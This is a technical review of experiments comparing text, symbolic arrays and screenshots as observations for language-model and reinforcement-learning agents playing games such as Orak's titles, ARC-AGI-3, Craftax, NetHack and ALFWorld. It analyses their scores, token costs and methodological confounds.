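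Some evidence also suggests that pictures need not handicap a recent agent. In *VISTA*, the agent played ARC-AGI-3 about equally well from pictures and from printed grids, and needed slightly fewer actions with pictures. That experiment replaced one form with the other and didn't test giving a model both. Running a current model twice through BALROG's harder games, with `max_image_history` set to 0 and then to 1, would test that directly.

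## Replacing text with images, and grids with pictures

BALROG's vision track adds a picture to the text, while other experiments replace one with the other. IsoBench (Fu et al., 2024), an early static test of this kind, presents the same problems in mathematics, science, algorithms and games as text and as pictures. Leading models of the time generally did better with text. Playing a game is a harder test because a reading error can lead to a bad move, which changes what the model sees afterwards.

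### Video games with matching text and screenshots

*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 12 commercial video games, normally giving them a text description of the game's state. To compare text with screenshots, it separated the games by whether a screenshot contains everything in the text. In Pokémon Red, for example, the text lists the player's items and the health of every Pokémon in the party, but a screenshot of the player walking through a town shows neither. A model could read that screenshot perfectly and still play badly because it lacked those facts.

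Park and colleagues therefore tested models on screenshots alone in only five games, where they judged that a player could derive all the text from the screen. These were the fighting game Street Fighter III, Super Mario, the farming game Stardew Valley, Baba Is You, and 2048, in which the player slides and merges numbered tiles. Each cell below gives the scores out of 100 for text alone, the image alone, and both together. The last row is calculated from the published figures.

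| Model | Street Fighter III | Super Mario | Stardew Valley | Baba Is You | 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.0 / 3.3 / 3.3 | 26.0 / 25.1 / 25.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 13.3 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 16.7 / 33.3 / 33.3 | 32.0 / 25.8 / 29.7 | 15.2 / 0.0 / 26.9 | 20.0 / 13.3 / 20.0 | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 29.7 / 23.7 / 24.3 | 34.1 / 27.1 / 27.1 | 81.4 / 0.0 / 41.9 | 20.0 / 6.7 / 20.0 | 5.6 / 1.8 / 5.4 |
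| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 / 16.7 / 20.0 | 38.0 / 28.5 / 40.9 | 59.2 / 7.6 / 60.0 | 73.3 / 20.0 / 86.7 | 5.1 / 5.5 / 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.7 / 23.3 / 33.3 | 28.7 / 25.6 / 22.6 | 53.6 / 0.0 / 49.8 | 46.7 / 20.0 / 20.0 | 5.3 / 8.4 / 6.7 |
| Mean | 15.3 / 20.1 / 22.8 | 31.8 / 26.4 / 29.2 | 41.9 / 1.5 / 35.7 | 34.7 / 12.0 / 29.3 | 3.3 / 3.3 / 3.2 |

Park and colleagues rank the models across the games and conclude that playing from images alone is much worse. In the averages for each game, most of the loss comes from Stardew Valley and Baba Is You. Every model did slightly worse with the image in Super Mario. The averages for text and images are the same in 2048, and four of the five models did better with the image in Street Fighter III.

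In Baba Is You, the text observation lists the active rules, as it does in BALROG's wrapper for Baba Is AI. A model given only the screenshot has to work out the rules from the word blocks.

The number of runs was small. Gemini's text score of 73.3, with a standard deviation of 46.2, is exactly what two solved runs and one run with partial credit of 20 would give. Claude's drop from 46.7 with text to 20.0 with text and an image is consistent with solving one run out of three with text and none with both. Claude's text score in Super Mario is 28.7 in one of the paper's tables and 31.7 in another, a difference about as large as the gap between its text and image scores.

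GPT-4o's fall from 81.4 to 0 in Stardew Valley is too large to be chance, but it may not be entirely due to difficulty reading the images. The text describes the state of the crops and soil, while the screen shows only the interior of the house when the player is inside. If the text still lists the crops then, the image-only agent lacks facts that the text agent has, and the game doesn't belong in the comparison.

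Street Fighter III has the opposite imbalance. The text gives the remaining time, the distance between the fighters, and each fighter's health and gauges. The screen shows all of this and also whether the opponent is crouching or in the middle of a kick, details that Park and colleagues suggest are difficult to put into words. Their selection of games therefore makes a loss with images easier to interpret than a gain. A model that does worse with the screenshot has failed to use information it received, whereas a gain may come from the additional information in the image.

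The prompts may also have favoured text. For each game, Park and colleagues used the prompting strategy that worked best for GPT-4o, and their main experiments gave models the state as text.

One study compared text alone with text plus an image in six games where the text contains more information than the screen. As in BALROG, adding an image lowered GPT-4o's score even though the text stayed the same, in this case from 85.3 to 53.5 in the courtroom game Ace Attorney. Claude's score in Pokémon Red rose from 63.9 to 72.2, although the standard deviation of its text-only score was 19.2.

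### Puzzles redrawn in characters

Commercial games make it difficult to match text and images exactly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had more control in *VisGym* because they wrote or adapted the tasks themselves. Their collection, released in January 2026, contains 17 visual tasks for vision-language models. They redrew four of these entirely in text characters, keeping the rules and actions the same: a two-dimensional maze, a sliding-block puzzle, Patch Reassembly (fitting pieces together) and Matchstick Equation (moving matches to correct an equation).

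The four models they tested responded differently:

| Model | Effect of replacing pictures with characters |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | better in most puzzles, often with three to four times the success rate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | better in one puzzle, worse in one, no significant change in two |
| Qwen3-VL-235B and GLM-4.5V | poor results in both forms |

GPT-5's improvement suggests that it could plan solutions to these puzzles but had trouble seeing them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had less to gain in at least two of the puzzles, the maze and the sliding blocks. Wang and colleagues found it the strongest of three leading models at both in the main tests with pictures, and they consider fine visual perception one of its strengths.

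The amount of history may also have contributed to GPT-5's improvement. The models normally received all earlier observations. In a separate test on four tasks, performance with pictures rose until the prompt contained about four turns and fell when it contained the full history. If old character drawings distract a model less than old pictures do, the character version has an advantage even when the model reads both equally well. Repeating the comparison with only four turns of history would test this.

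Matchstick Equation reversed the usual result, and all the models did substantially better with the picture. Wang and colleagues drew the equation in the style of figlet, a program that builds large letters out of ordinary characters. They attribute the poor results to the irregular shapes and spacing this produces. A simpler drawing of the same kind, with a 6 on the left and an 8 on the right, shows the difficulty:

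```
 _   _
|_  |_|
|_| |_|
```

The 8 differs from a 6 by only one character, the upright bar at the end of the second line. To read either digit, a model has to combine pieces from three lines of text, and one extra space would move part of a digit out of place. In a character map of a maze, by contrast, each character represents a whole cell. To read the matchstick drawing, the model has to recognize a shape from its strokes, a visual task that the text format makes harder.

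The models had trouble reading the matchstick pictures too. Wang and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro pairs of pictures, each showing a puzzle's start and its solution, and asked whether the two looked exactly the same. It wrongly answered yes for 57 per cent of the Matchstick Equation pairs, compared with none of the Patch Reassembly pairs. Despite these errors, the models did better with the picture than with the text characters. A better text version would label each digit and list its filled match positions, so that the model wouldn't have to recognize shapes.

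Models also find it harder to tell from pictures what their moves have done. In the standard version of each task, they receive text describing the result of each move, such as "executed" or a message that the player has hit a wall. When Wang and colleagues removed these messages from four tasks, leaving only the pictures, the average performance of all four models fell. Scores for playing from images may therefore depend partly on the accompanying text.

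### Several notations for the same board

Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2024), in *LMAct*, compared more than one kind of text with pictures. They tested whether models could learn to act from examples, with up to 512 complete games by an expert player in the prompt. Three of their six tasks came in several forms:

| Task | Text forms | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | board drawn in characters | the board |
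| Grid world | map; coordinates of the player and the target | the grid, drawn with Crafter's tiles |
| Chess | board drawn in characters; FEN; PGN | the board |

FEN is a standard code that describes a chess position in one line. PGN lists the moves of the game so far.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 played tic-tac-toe at expert level against a random opponent when it read the board as text, but struggled to beat the same kind of opponent when it read the board from pictures. The two Gemini 1.5 models made mostly legal moves from the text board, but up to about 60 per cent of their moves from pictures were illegal. They had probably misread which squares were free, since the main way to break the rules of tic-tac-toe is to choose an occupied square.

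The same o1 model did well with pictures in the grid world, where the player walks across an empty 10 × 10 floor to a target. Small errors matter less there than in tic-tac-toe, where misreading one square can lose the game. If a model misjudges the target's position by one cell, its next step is usually still in the right direction, and it can look again afterwards.

The best form of observation also depended on the number of examples. As Ruoss and colleagues added examples, most models got worse with character maps of the grid world, while the Gemini 1.5 models steadily improved with coordinates or pictures. Examples could have helped models learn the order of the coordinates. In the sample observation, `[2, 7]` places the player in row 2 and column 7, whereas many readers would expect the horizontal position first. The prompt didn't describe the task, so a model had to work out the order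 from the examples or from the results of its own moves.

Models got their best chess results with PGN, even though it requires the reader to replay every move, while a picture or a character drawing shows where the pieces stand. This is evidence against the idea that a form works best when it makes the layout visible. The pattern was especially clear for GPT-4o, although it still lost most of its games against a deliberately weakened chess program. PGN preserves the history of the game, which a single board omits, but it more likely succeeded because the models' training data contained many chess games recorded as lists of moves.

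Ruoss and colleagues also report how many tokens the models of 2024 used for a picture. Gemini used 258 for any picture. GPT-4o used 85 at low resolution and, at high resolution, 255 for a picture of 512 × 512 pixels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used width × height / 750, or about 350 for a picture of that size. The grid-world coordinates take only around 20 tokens, but the map probably takes about 300, as many as a picture, because Ruoss and colleagues write each of its 144 cells as a word such as "tile" between vertical bars.

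The models limited the number of images in a prompt as well as the number of tokens. GPT-4o accepted at most 250 images and Claude at most 100. A single long example could contain as many as 100 images, so a prompt could reach the image limit well before it filled the model's context.

### Programs that read the screen for the model

If models play badly because they misread pictures, a separate program can convert the pictures to text for them. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) measures the effect of such a program in six games. Its harness has optional modules, including a perception module that gives the model a text description and a memory module that records recent moves and lessons from them. The table below compares play from the screenshot with play through the perception module alone, averaged over three runs. The paper's results table labels the perception module "+Vision", although it replaces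 the picture with text. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle like MiniHack's Boxoban.

| Model | Sokoban: picture → text | 2048: picture → text |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.3 → 5.3 | 97.6 → 117.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 → 6.0 | 120.5 → 117.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 → 0.7 | 114.2 → 115.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0 → 0.0 | 44.6 → 73.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 → 0.0 | 57.8 → 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 → 0.0 | 70.4 → 73.3 |

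In Sokoban, o4-mini scored four times as high with text as with images, and Gemini scored six times as high. The last three models in the table scored zero with both, so their results don't show whether they read the board poorly or planned poorly. Misreading the board is harmful in Sokoban because, as in Boxoban, a misplaced box may be stuck for good.

In 2048, a random player scores 100.4. The last three models scored well below that when given the picture, and still below it when given text. The memory module, without the perception module, raised all three to between 98 and 107. Their main problem was probably one that a record of past moves could fix, such as repeating a move that has no effect. The board has only 16 cells with large printed numbers, so there is less to misread.

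In the grid games, the perception module takes the positions of objects from the game's internal data, not from the screen, and writes them as a table with entries such as "Box at (2,3)". The improvement in Sokoban is therefore the benefit of perception without errors, whereas a program that had to interpret the screenshot would make mistakes.

*lmgame-Bench* generates text from the screen image only for Super Mario Bros and Ace Attorney, where OpenAI's o3 describes the important visual elements. The paper reports that these descriptions contributed less, and that success still depended mainly on the playing model's own vision. With all modules switched on, scores rose significantly in every game except Super Mario Bros, though the memory module may account for the gain in Ace Attorney.

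*General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) describes a similar design in which a vision-language model converts the screen into text. Before the model sees the picture, the harness draws grid lines and coordinate labels on it to reduce reading errors. The model can then look up a box's row and column instead of estimating them, which gives the picture some of the precision of a coordinate list.

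### ARC-AGI-3 and its efficiency score

The experiments described so far replace pictures with text. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, has let researchers test the reverse. Its official interface for language models prints each frame as a 64 × 64 grid of integers, each standing for a colour. If an action sets off a short animation, the interface sends up to seven frames.

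The games come without instructions. A player has to discover what the objects do and what the goal is, then apply that knowledge in later levels that add complications. In one game, black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line, and the player has to cover all the yellow targets.

The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, rewards players for solving levels in few actions. For each completed level, it compares the agent's number of actions, a, with a human reference, h, taken from people who completed the level on their first attempt at the game:

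level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the reference gets a quarter of the credit, and an unfinished level scores 0. In the average for a game, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose an agent plays a game with three levels. It matches the human reference on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and never finishes level 3. Its score is

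(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0) / (1 + 2 + 3) = 0.25,

or 25 on a scale of 100. The game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 3/6 here. Unusually fast play on one level can make up for slow play on another, but it can't make up for a level left unfinished.

Most of the high-scoring systems for ARC-AGI-3 read the integer grids and write programs that simulate each game's rules. *VISTA* (MIT, October 2026) instead gives models pictures and lets them reason in ordinary language. Several of the MIT researchers had also worked on *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (CVPR 2026), which applies a vision-based model to the older, static ARC puzzles.

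### The same frames as numbers and as pictures

The researchers built their harness in steps and tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games after each step. Every row in this table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official version with integer grids | 13.33 |
| Pictures instead of integer grids | 47.32 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation with summaries of old turns | 65.82 |
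| Two files for the model's notes | 70.05 |
| Stored frames that the model can reopen and enlarge | 94.10 |
| Exact colour values on request | 99.00 |

The scores of 13.33 and 47.32 come from different set-ups, though the main text of *VISTA* presents the jump between them as evidence that pictures are important. The ARC Prize Foundation obtained the lower score through OpenAI's API, while all the others were obtained through a subscription to OpenAI's coding tool. The paper's appendix warns that the official score is only an external reference. The paper also cites an OpenAI post in which, according to its title, two settings tripled the company's ARC-AGI-3 scores, a gain nearly as large as the apparent effect of the pictures.

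A later test in the same paper is much better controlled, because it replaced the pictures in the finished harness with integer grids and left everything else unchanged. The scores were similar, and the agent needed slightly fewer actions with pictures. The largest difference was in token use, which was 71.9 million tokens per game with integer grids and 30.7 million with pictures.

The similar scores are weak evidence that the two forms are equally easy to read, since the agent had almost reached the maximum. With pictures, GPT-5.6 Sol earned full marks in 24 of the 25 games and lost its one point in the other, where it took 1,135 actions against a human reference of 776. As with BabyAI, harder games or a weaker model would be a better test. The researchers also note that the models came out after the public games, so the games may have been in their training data.

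The condition with pictures also mixes images and numbers, because the model can look up the exact colour values of any region. Adding this tool raised the score from 94.10 to 99.00, so pictures alone left out or blurred some details that mattered.

### Why token cost affected memory

An integer grid takes roughly 4,000 tokens, about one per cell, while a picture of the same frame takes about 308. The researchers suspect that this difference gave pictures an advantage in the simple harness, which deletes the oldest turns when the model's 175,000-token context is full.

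An action that returns seven frames uses about 28,000 tokens as integers and 2,200 as pictures. Ignoring all other text, the context can hold the results of six such actions as integers or almost eighty as pictures. A player that has to discover the rules by experiment will do badly if it forgets its experiments after six moves. In the finished harness, the model keeps notes and can look up old frames, so forgetting matters less. This could explain why integer grids cost more in that harness but didn't lower the score much.

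Pictures can be so compact because one image token covers many cells, about 13 in this case. ARC-AGI-3 frames contain large areas of a single colour. A list of integers repeats the same number for every cell in such an area, while a vision model can represent the area as one shape. Pictures also make some relations easier to see. In the mirror game, a model reading integers has to match cells in different parts of a long sequence to notice the symmetry. But the published comparison combines all 25 games, so it doesn't show whether pictures helped more in that game than in others.

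The tool for enlarging parts of a picture reduces reading errors. In a separate test, the model answered 39 questions about single images from a benchmark called BabyVision, which require tracing a path through a maze or following tangled lines. Accuracy rose from 41.0 per cent with the benchmark's usual method to 63.2 per cent when the model could enlarge regions and read exact colours. People score about 92 per cent. These questions have no game history to remember, so the improvement must come from examining the image more closely.

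### Changing how the picture is drawn

The researchers also varied the image resolution while keeping the game the same. Drawing each cell as a block of 4 × 4 pixels instead of 8 × 8 reduced a frame from 308 tokens to 77 and left the score about the same. With blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, a frame took 20 tokens, each representing about 200 cells, and performance fell. Blocks of 16 × 16 pixels used 1,229 tokens without improving the results.

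Redrawing the games in three dimensions had a larger effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 99.00 to 84.12, and its total actions rose from 9,126 to 20,640, more than the human reference of 17,135 for the flat versions. The model did equally well from integer grids and flat pictures, but comparing the grids only with the 3D pictures would have made the integers seem clearly better.

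## Reinforcement-learning policies trained on text, arrays or pixels

A policy trained in a game can learn any code that the renderer uses consistently, whereas a language model that has never practised the game has to read its observations with skills it learned elsewhere. For example, a network starting from random weights would need about as much practice to learn Minigrid's code for a key if it were 9 instead of 5. The rendering can still affect how long training takes, how much computing time the policy needs, its final score and how well it copes with new levels.

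Two policies can end up equally good after very different amounts of practice, so learning speed needs its own measure. Carta and colleagues, who trained a language model in BabyAI-Text, average the success rate over the whole of training:

SE = (1/T) × Σ SRₜ

SRₜ is the success rate after t steps, and T is the total number of steps. A policy that solves no tasks for the first tenth of its training and 90 per cent of them from then on has an SE of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the jump comes after nine tenths of training instead, the SE is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

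### Sentences, label maps and pixels in ViZDoom

ViZDoom is a research version of the first-person shooter Doom. For each moment of play, it can supply the screen image and a segmentation map. The map has one layer for each type of object or creature, with a 1 wherever that type appears and a 0 everywhere else. In *Language is Power*, Schwartz, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2019) trained agents on the images, on the segmentation maps and on sentences.

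A program wrote the sentences from the segmentation map. It divided the screen into patches representing directions and distances from the player, counted the objects in each patch and put the result into words. For each patch in each frame, it randomly chose one of ten sentence generators. The generators differed in vocabulary and sentence structure, so the network had to learn that different sentences could describe the same scene.

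The text network converts each word into a vector, giving similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. A convolutional network then scans the sequence of vectors for useful patterns, much as an image network scans a picture. Schwartz and colleagues trained agents with the common algorithms DQN, which estimates the future reward of each action, and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly in small steps. They used the same training settings for every rendering and the network sizes that worked best for the visual agents.

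The agents earned rewards for killing enemies. They faced fireballs in one scenario, charging enemies in another, and both in a "super" scenario. Schwartz and colleagues filled the super scenario with useless items to put the text agents at a disadvantage, because every item made the description longer but left the picture the same size. The descriptions averaged over 250 words.

Averaged over five training runs, the text agents generally earned the most reward, although their lead shrank in the more complex scenarios. With DQN, they had no clear advantage over the segmentation-map agents against the charging enemies. Among the visual agents, those using segmentation maps beat those using pictures with DQN but lost to them with PPO. Adding useless objects affected the picture agents least, but those agents scored much lower to begin with.

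The simulator's labels probably explain much of the gap between text and pictures. The sentences name every monster and medical kit, while a network that sees only pixels has to learn from its rewards what these things look like. But the labels can't explain why text did better than segmentation maps, because the program wrote the sentences from those maps. The sentences contain less information than the maps, since they leave out shapes and exact positions.

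Text may have outperformed segmentation maps because the program had already done the counting and grouping before the network received its input. The agents did about equally well whether the program divided the screen into 3 or 31 horizontal patches, so a rough direction seems to have been enough. The sentences included that direction, whereas the segmentation network had to extract it from the whole map.

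For three patches and ten types of object, a list of 30 numbers could supply the same counts without language. Schwartz and colleagues mention such feature vectors as a common way to represent a state, but their experiments compare text with only pictures and segmentation maps. The results therefore support giving an agent a good summary of the scene, but do not show whether the summary should be in words.

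*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation* (2025) gives ViZDoom agents the colour picture, a mask of perfect object labels, or both. An agent that gets both still sees the whole picture, so any improvement over the picture alone must come from the labels.

Text observations can also be generated from images. Rahman and Xue, in *Natural Language-based State Representation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compress images into descriptions and report that policies trained on these descriptions perform better than policies trained on the images. The program that writes the descriptions can already recognize objects, so the policy doesn't have to learn this from rewards.

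### A pretrained language model in BabyAI-Text

The networks in ViZDoom had to learn the game from scratch, even if their word vectors captured some similarities in meaning. Carta and colleagues started with Flan-T5, a 780-million-parameter language model already trained to follow written instructions. Its prompt contained the possible actions, the goal, the last three observations (written as BabyAI-Text's template sentences) and the last two actions.

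The model did not write a reply. For each action a, such as "turn left", a program added up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the action's tokens, and converted the totals into a probability for each action:

score(a) = Σ log P(token | prompt, earlier tokens of a)

P(a) = exp(score(a)) / Σ exp(score(b))

The second sum covers all six possible actions b. The program sampled an action from these probabilities, so the model could never produce an invalid one. PPO then adjusted the model's weights to make rewarded actions more likely.

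The training tasks took place in a single room with eight irrelevant objects. In each task, the agent had to go to an object, pick one up, place one next to another, do two things in a given order, or find the right key and unlock a door. Carta and colleagues compared the tuned model, GFlan-T5, with three other agents, with four training runs per agent.

| Agent | Parameters | Observation | Weights before training | Success rate |
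|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlan-T5 | 780 million | text | pretrained | 0.8 after 250,000 steps; 0.9 after about 600,000 |
| Symbolic-PPO | 1 million | arrays | random | almost 0.4 after 1.5 million |
| DRRN | 1 million | text | random | below 0.2 after 1.5 million |
| NPAE-Flan-T5 | 780 million | text | random, except for the word vectors | below 0.2 after 1.5 million |

With pretraining alone, Flan-T5 completed 11 per cent of the test tasks, compared with 15 per cent for random actions. After 1.5 million steps of tuning, it completed 89 per cent.

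GFlan-T5's success rate varied widely between tasks, despite the overall figure of 89 per cent. It mastered going to objects and picking them up, but it completed only 22 per cent of two-part tasks worded with "then" and 17 per cent of those worded with "after", and it had no reliable strategy for locked doors. An equally weighted average over the five kinds of task could not exceed (4 + 0.22) / 5, or about 84 per cent, even if it had solved every task of the other four kinds. Carta and colleagues explain that tasks agents finish quickly count more often in their averages. The ranking of the agents is therefore more reliable than the exact success rates.

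A network starting from random weights seems to learn more easily from arrays than from text. Carta and colleagues tested this by training Symbolic-PPO, which reads arrays, and DRRN, which reads text, to go to a red ball in an otherwise empty room. The two networks were about the same size, and both had recurrent memory. Symbolic-PPO learned faster. Carta and colleagues would have expected DRRN's learning algorithm to need less practice, so they attribute the result to the observations. They argue that an array already contains the geometry of the room, while a text agent has to learn how phrases such as "2 steps left" relate to space. The evidence is only suggestive, because each agent was trained just twice and the two used different algorithms.

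A pretrained model, by contrast, learned the harder mixture of tasks from text much faster than a small new network learned it from arrays. Size alone can't explain this, because NPAE-Flan-T5 had the same architecture with random initial weights and failed. But the comparison may be unfair, because the paper lists only one PPO learning rate, 0.000001, taken from earlier work on tuning pretrained language models. If NPAE-Flan-T5 used the same rate, its weights may have changed too slowly for it to learn much.

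Further tests suggest that pretraining helps most when the actions are also in words. Carta and colleagues kept Flan-T5's pretrained weights but replaced its word output with a new layer that chose among the six actions. On the task of going to an object, this version took about 250,000 steps to outperform networks without pretraining. They suspect it first had to learn to connect the new layer to what the model had learned in pretraining. Model size also matters, since a pretrained version with 80 million parameters learned much less well than the one with 780 million.

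The pretrained model could also learn commands whose meanings contradicted its pretraining. Carta and colleagues swapped "turn left" and "turn right", so that each command turned the agent the other way. The model did worse at the very start than with the normal commands, then reached a similar level at a similar speed. The tuned model also handled renamed objects well.

Irrelevant objects slowed the array agent more than the text agent. When their number rose from 4 to 16, Symbolic-PPO's success rate fell by 38 per cent and GFlan-T5's by 14 per cent, even though each visible object added a sentence to its prompt. Carta and colleagues suggest that the language model quickly learns to focus on the object named in the goal.

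GFlan-T5 needed less practice than the small networks, but each step took far more computing. With 32 copies of the game running in parallel and six actions to score in each, one step required 192 passes through the model. A single experiment used eight Nvidia A100 graphics cards, and all the experiments together took 18,880 hours of A100 time. The extra computing is worthwhile when steps in the environment are slow or expensive. In a fast simulator, a small network can make up for slower learning with far more practice.

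### Craftax's arrays and pictures

In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote Crafter so that the game and the policy's training both run on a graphics card, and called this version Craftax-Classic. They also made Craftax, a larger game with nine floors, more creatures and some mechanics inspired by NetHack. Both games offer image and symbolic-array observations.

| Game | Visible cells | Picture | Numbers in the picture | Numbers in the array |
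|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax-Classic | 7 × 9 | 63 × 63 × 3 | 11,907 | 1,345 |
| Craftax | 9 × 11 | 110 × 130 × 3 | 42,900 | 8,268 |

In Craftax, most of the array describes the visible cells. Each cell has separate groups of zeros and ones for the type of block, the item and the creature, followed by a number for the amount of light. The rest of the array contains the player's inventory and condition. It stores n pieces of an item as √n / 10, so 9 diamonds become 0.3 and the maximum of 99 becomes almost 1. This keeps the numbers in a similar range while making the difference between 1 and 2 diamonds larger than the difference between 98 and 99.

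The array also omits what the player can't see in the dark. The renderer removes the block, item and creature from any cell whose light level is below 0.05. Crafter's text wrapper, however, probably describes zombies that darkness hides in the image.

In Craftax-Classic, as in Crafter, the renderer shrinks each 16 × 16-pixel cell to 7 × 7 pixels. Craftax displays inventory counts above 9 in a smaller font, and many of the digits were impossible to tell apart at that size, so Matthews and colleagues shrank the cells only to 10 × 10 pixels.

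The symbolic versions, which use arrays, run about ten times as fast as the pixel versions. In the headline comparison, Craftax-Classic trains 257 times as fast as the original Crafter, but Matthews and colleagues measured Craftax-Classic with arrays (405,618 steps per second) and Crafter with pixels (1,580). If the factor of ten also applies to this measurement, Craftax-Classic with pixels would be only about 26 times as fast as Crafter, and the rest of the gain would come from changing the observation.

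With the symbolic version, a PPO agent reached about 90 per cent of the maximum reward in Craftax-Classic after one billion steps, which took 51 minutes on one graphics card. At a tenth of the speed, the run would take about eight and a half hours. Agents on Crafter's usual leaderboard are limited to one million steps and observe images, so the much higher reward in Craftax-Classic does not show that arrays made the game easier.

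Matthews and colleagues ran their benchmarks only with arrays. They argue that exploration and memory, the abilities they want to test, do not depend much on the form of the observation, and that pixels only add a step for the network to learn. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but without scores for the pixel versions, the effect of that extra step on performance is unknown. An agent that spends much of its training learning to recognize iron might also explore less well.

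Matthews and colleagues first tried convolutional networks for the map, but fully connected networks consistently did better, which bears on the argument that arrays help because they preserve the geometry of a scene. Fully connected networks receive the array as a flat list, with no built-in information about which cells are neighbours. But each cell always occupies the same place in the list, so a network can learn separately what a zombie directly to the left means. Fixed positions may therefore help a new network as much as preserving the grid does.

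Craftax also includes a text renderer, which Matthews and colleagues did not use in their experiments. It describes each visible cell in a form such as "troll on torch on path" and lists possessions as "DIAMOND: 2". The simulator can therefore render the same game as an array, a picture or text. Training small networks on each form, with the same algorithm and number of steps, would show how much each one slows learning.

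### Menus and item letters in NetHack

In NetHack, agents trained on arrays may lack information that the game gives only in words. *Revisiting the NetHack Learning Environment* argues that many agents can't read the game's menus or reliably choose an item, however long they train. Human players use menus to pick up things from a pile, open containers and cast spells. In the usual set-ups for agents without a language model, the menu is partly or entirely missing from the observation. An agent may not know that a menu is open and may select an item by accident when it tries to walk.

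Choosing an item from the inventory is also difficult because the agent has to find the valid letters in a message and match them to the items it carries. When a player decides to throw something, for example, the game displays a prompt listing the valid letters, such as `abh`. Some set-ups avoid the problem by making the choice for the agent. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) explains that a standard NetHack task includes the command `eat` but often lacks the key for the food's inventory letter, so the agent can't eat and eventually starves. The paper adopts a workaround in which the program picks a valid item at random.

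The 2026 study changes both the agent's observations and its available actions. The table lists the three main changes, along with small MiniHack levels that test them.

| Part of the game | Change | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Menus | adds the menu's text to the observation, with actions such as `menu_option_1` | pick up only the gem named "pick me up" |
| Item prompts | replaces the letters with descriptions of the items, and uses the same numbered actions | drop only the gem named "put me down" |
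| Inventory | shows all carried items at all times | choose to fight fire or ice monsters, depending on which protective ring the character wears |

The study first tried standard tokenizers to turn text into numbers, but these slowed training too much. They also suit ordinary text better than NetHack's, in which "wand", "potion" and "uncursed" are among the 50 most common words. The study instead uses a vocabulary of the 3,000 most common words in messages from recorded human games. The network learns a vector for each word and combines the vectors without regard to word order (a bag of words).

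A bag of words is fast but can lose meaning. "The little dog bites the jackal" and "The jackal bites the little dog" contain the same words, so they produce the same input. The difference matters to a player because the dog may be a pet. Word order matters less for inventory items such as "uncursed food ration". The network processes each item separately and adds up the results, so rearranging the inventory doesn't change the sum.

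Another change gives the agent its character's race, role and alignment. These affect the character's abilities and which monsters are hostile, but agents often have to infer them from the character's equipment. The program opens the game's attributes screen once at the start, extracts the information and adds it to every later observation.

The MiniHack agents learned to complete all three test levels with the new interface. The ring level gives the clearest evidence that the observation itself helped, because completing it depends on knowing which ring the character is wearing. In the two gem levels, the agent received both new text and new actions, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

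In the full game, the changes together produced a "modest" improvement in PPO's scout score, which increases whenever the player sees a new part of the dungeon. The study used scout score instead of the game's own score because an agent can collect unlimited points in the game by staying on easy levels and killing monsters. But scout score may undervalue better use of items, because an agent can explore the first few levels without reading many menus. It is also possible that PPO learned to operate the menus without learning when the items would help.

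Changing the available actions can change how an agent plays even when the map stays the same. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026), which gives its agent NetHack's full set of actions, reports that the agent learned a three-key sequence that makes the character wait and heal for 99 turns. An agent without the number keys would need a separate action for each turn. If researchers compare text and arrays in NetHack but give only the text agent these keys, they will learn little about the effect of the observations.

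MiniHack can crop its map to a square centred on the player. This removes distant parts of the level, but *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* explains that it can make learning easier. A monster to the player's left then appears in the same place in the array wherever the player stands, so a new network no longer has to learn separately what to do at each position on the map.

### From a text household to a visual one

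*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) adds a text version to a simulated household to test whether a policy trained on text is useful in a world that it can observe only through pictures. In the visual version, a robot sees rooms through a camera and performs tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. The text version describes the same rooms in template sentences and accepts commands such as "put mug 1 on desk 2".

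The BUTLER agent has three parts. A vision program, Mask R-CNN, finds objects in the camera image, and the agent inserts their names into a sentence, such as "On table 1, you see a mug 1". A transformer network reads the sentence and writes a command. A controller then turns the command into small movements, using a map of the room it receives in advance. The transformer can learn entirely in the text household because the vision program later supplies sentences of the same kind.

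BUTLER learned by imitation after reinforcement learning failed. The agent had to write commands one token at a time, and Shridhar and colleagues estimate that it would write a valid ten-token command by chance with a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so it would practically never receive a reward to learn from. For imitation, a hand-written expert program supplied the correct action in the situations that the agent reached while playing. Flan-T5 avoided the problem of writing valid commands in BabyAI-Text because it only had to choose among six complete actions.

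Part of this ability carried over to the visual household. The table gives success rates for agents trained on all six types of task.

| Test | Familiar rooms (%) | New rooms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text household | 40 | 35 |
| Visual household, perfect object recognition and movement | 37 | 26 |
| Visual household, BUTLER's own vision and controller | 19 | 10 |

In new rooms, BUTLER's success rate fell by 9 points when it moved from the text game to the visual household with perfect information. The text game omits some physical limits, so an agent can, for example, put a large pot into a small microwave. The rate fell by another 16 points when BUTLER had to find the objects and move the robot itself. Shridhar and colleagues changed vision and movement together, so the results don't show which caused more failures.

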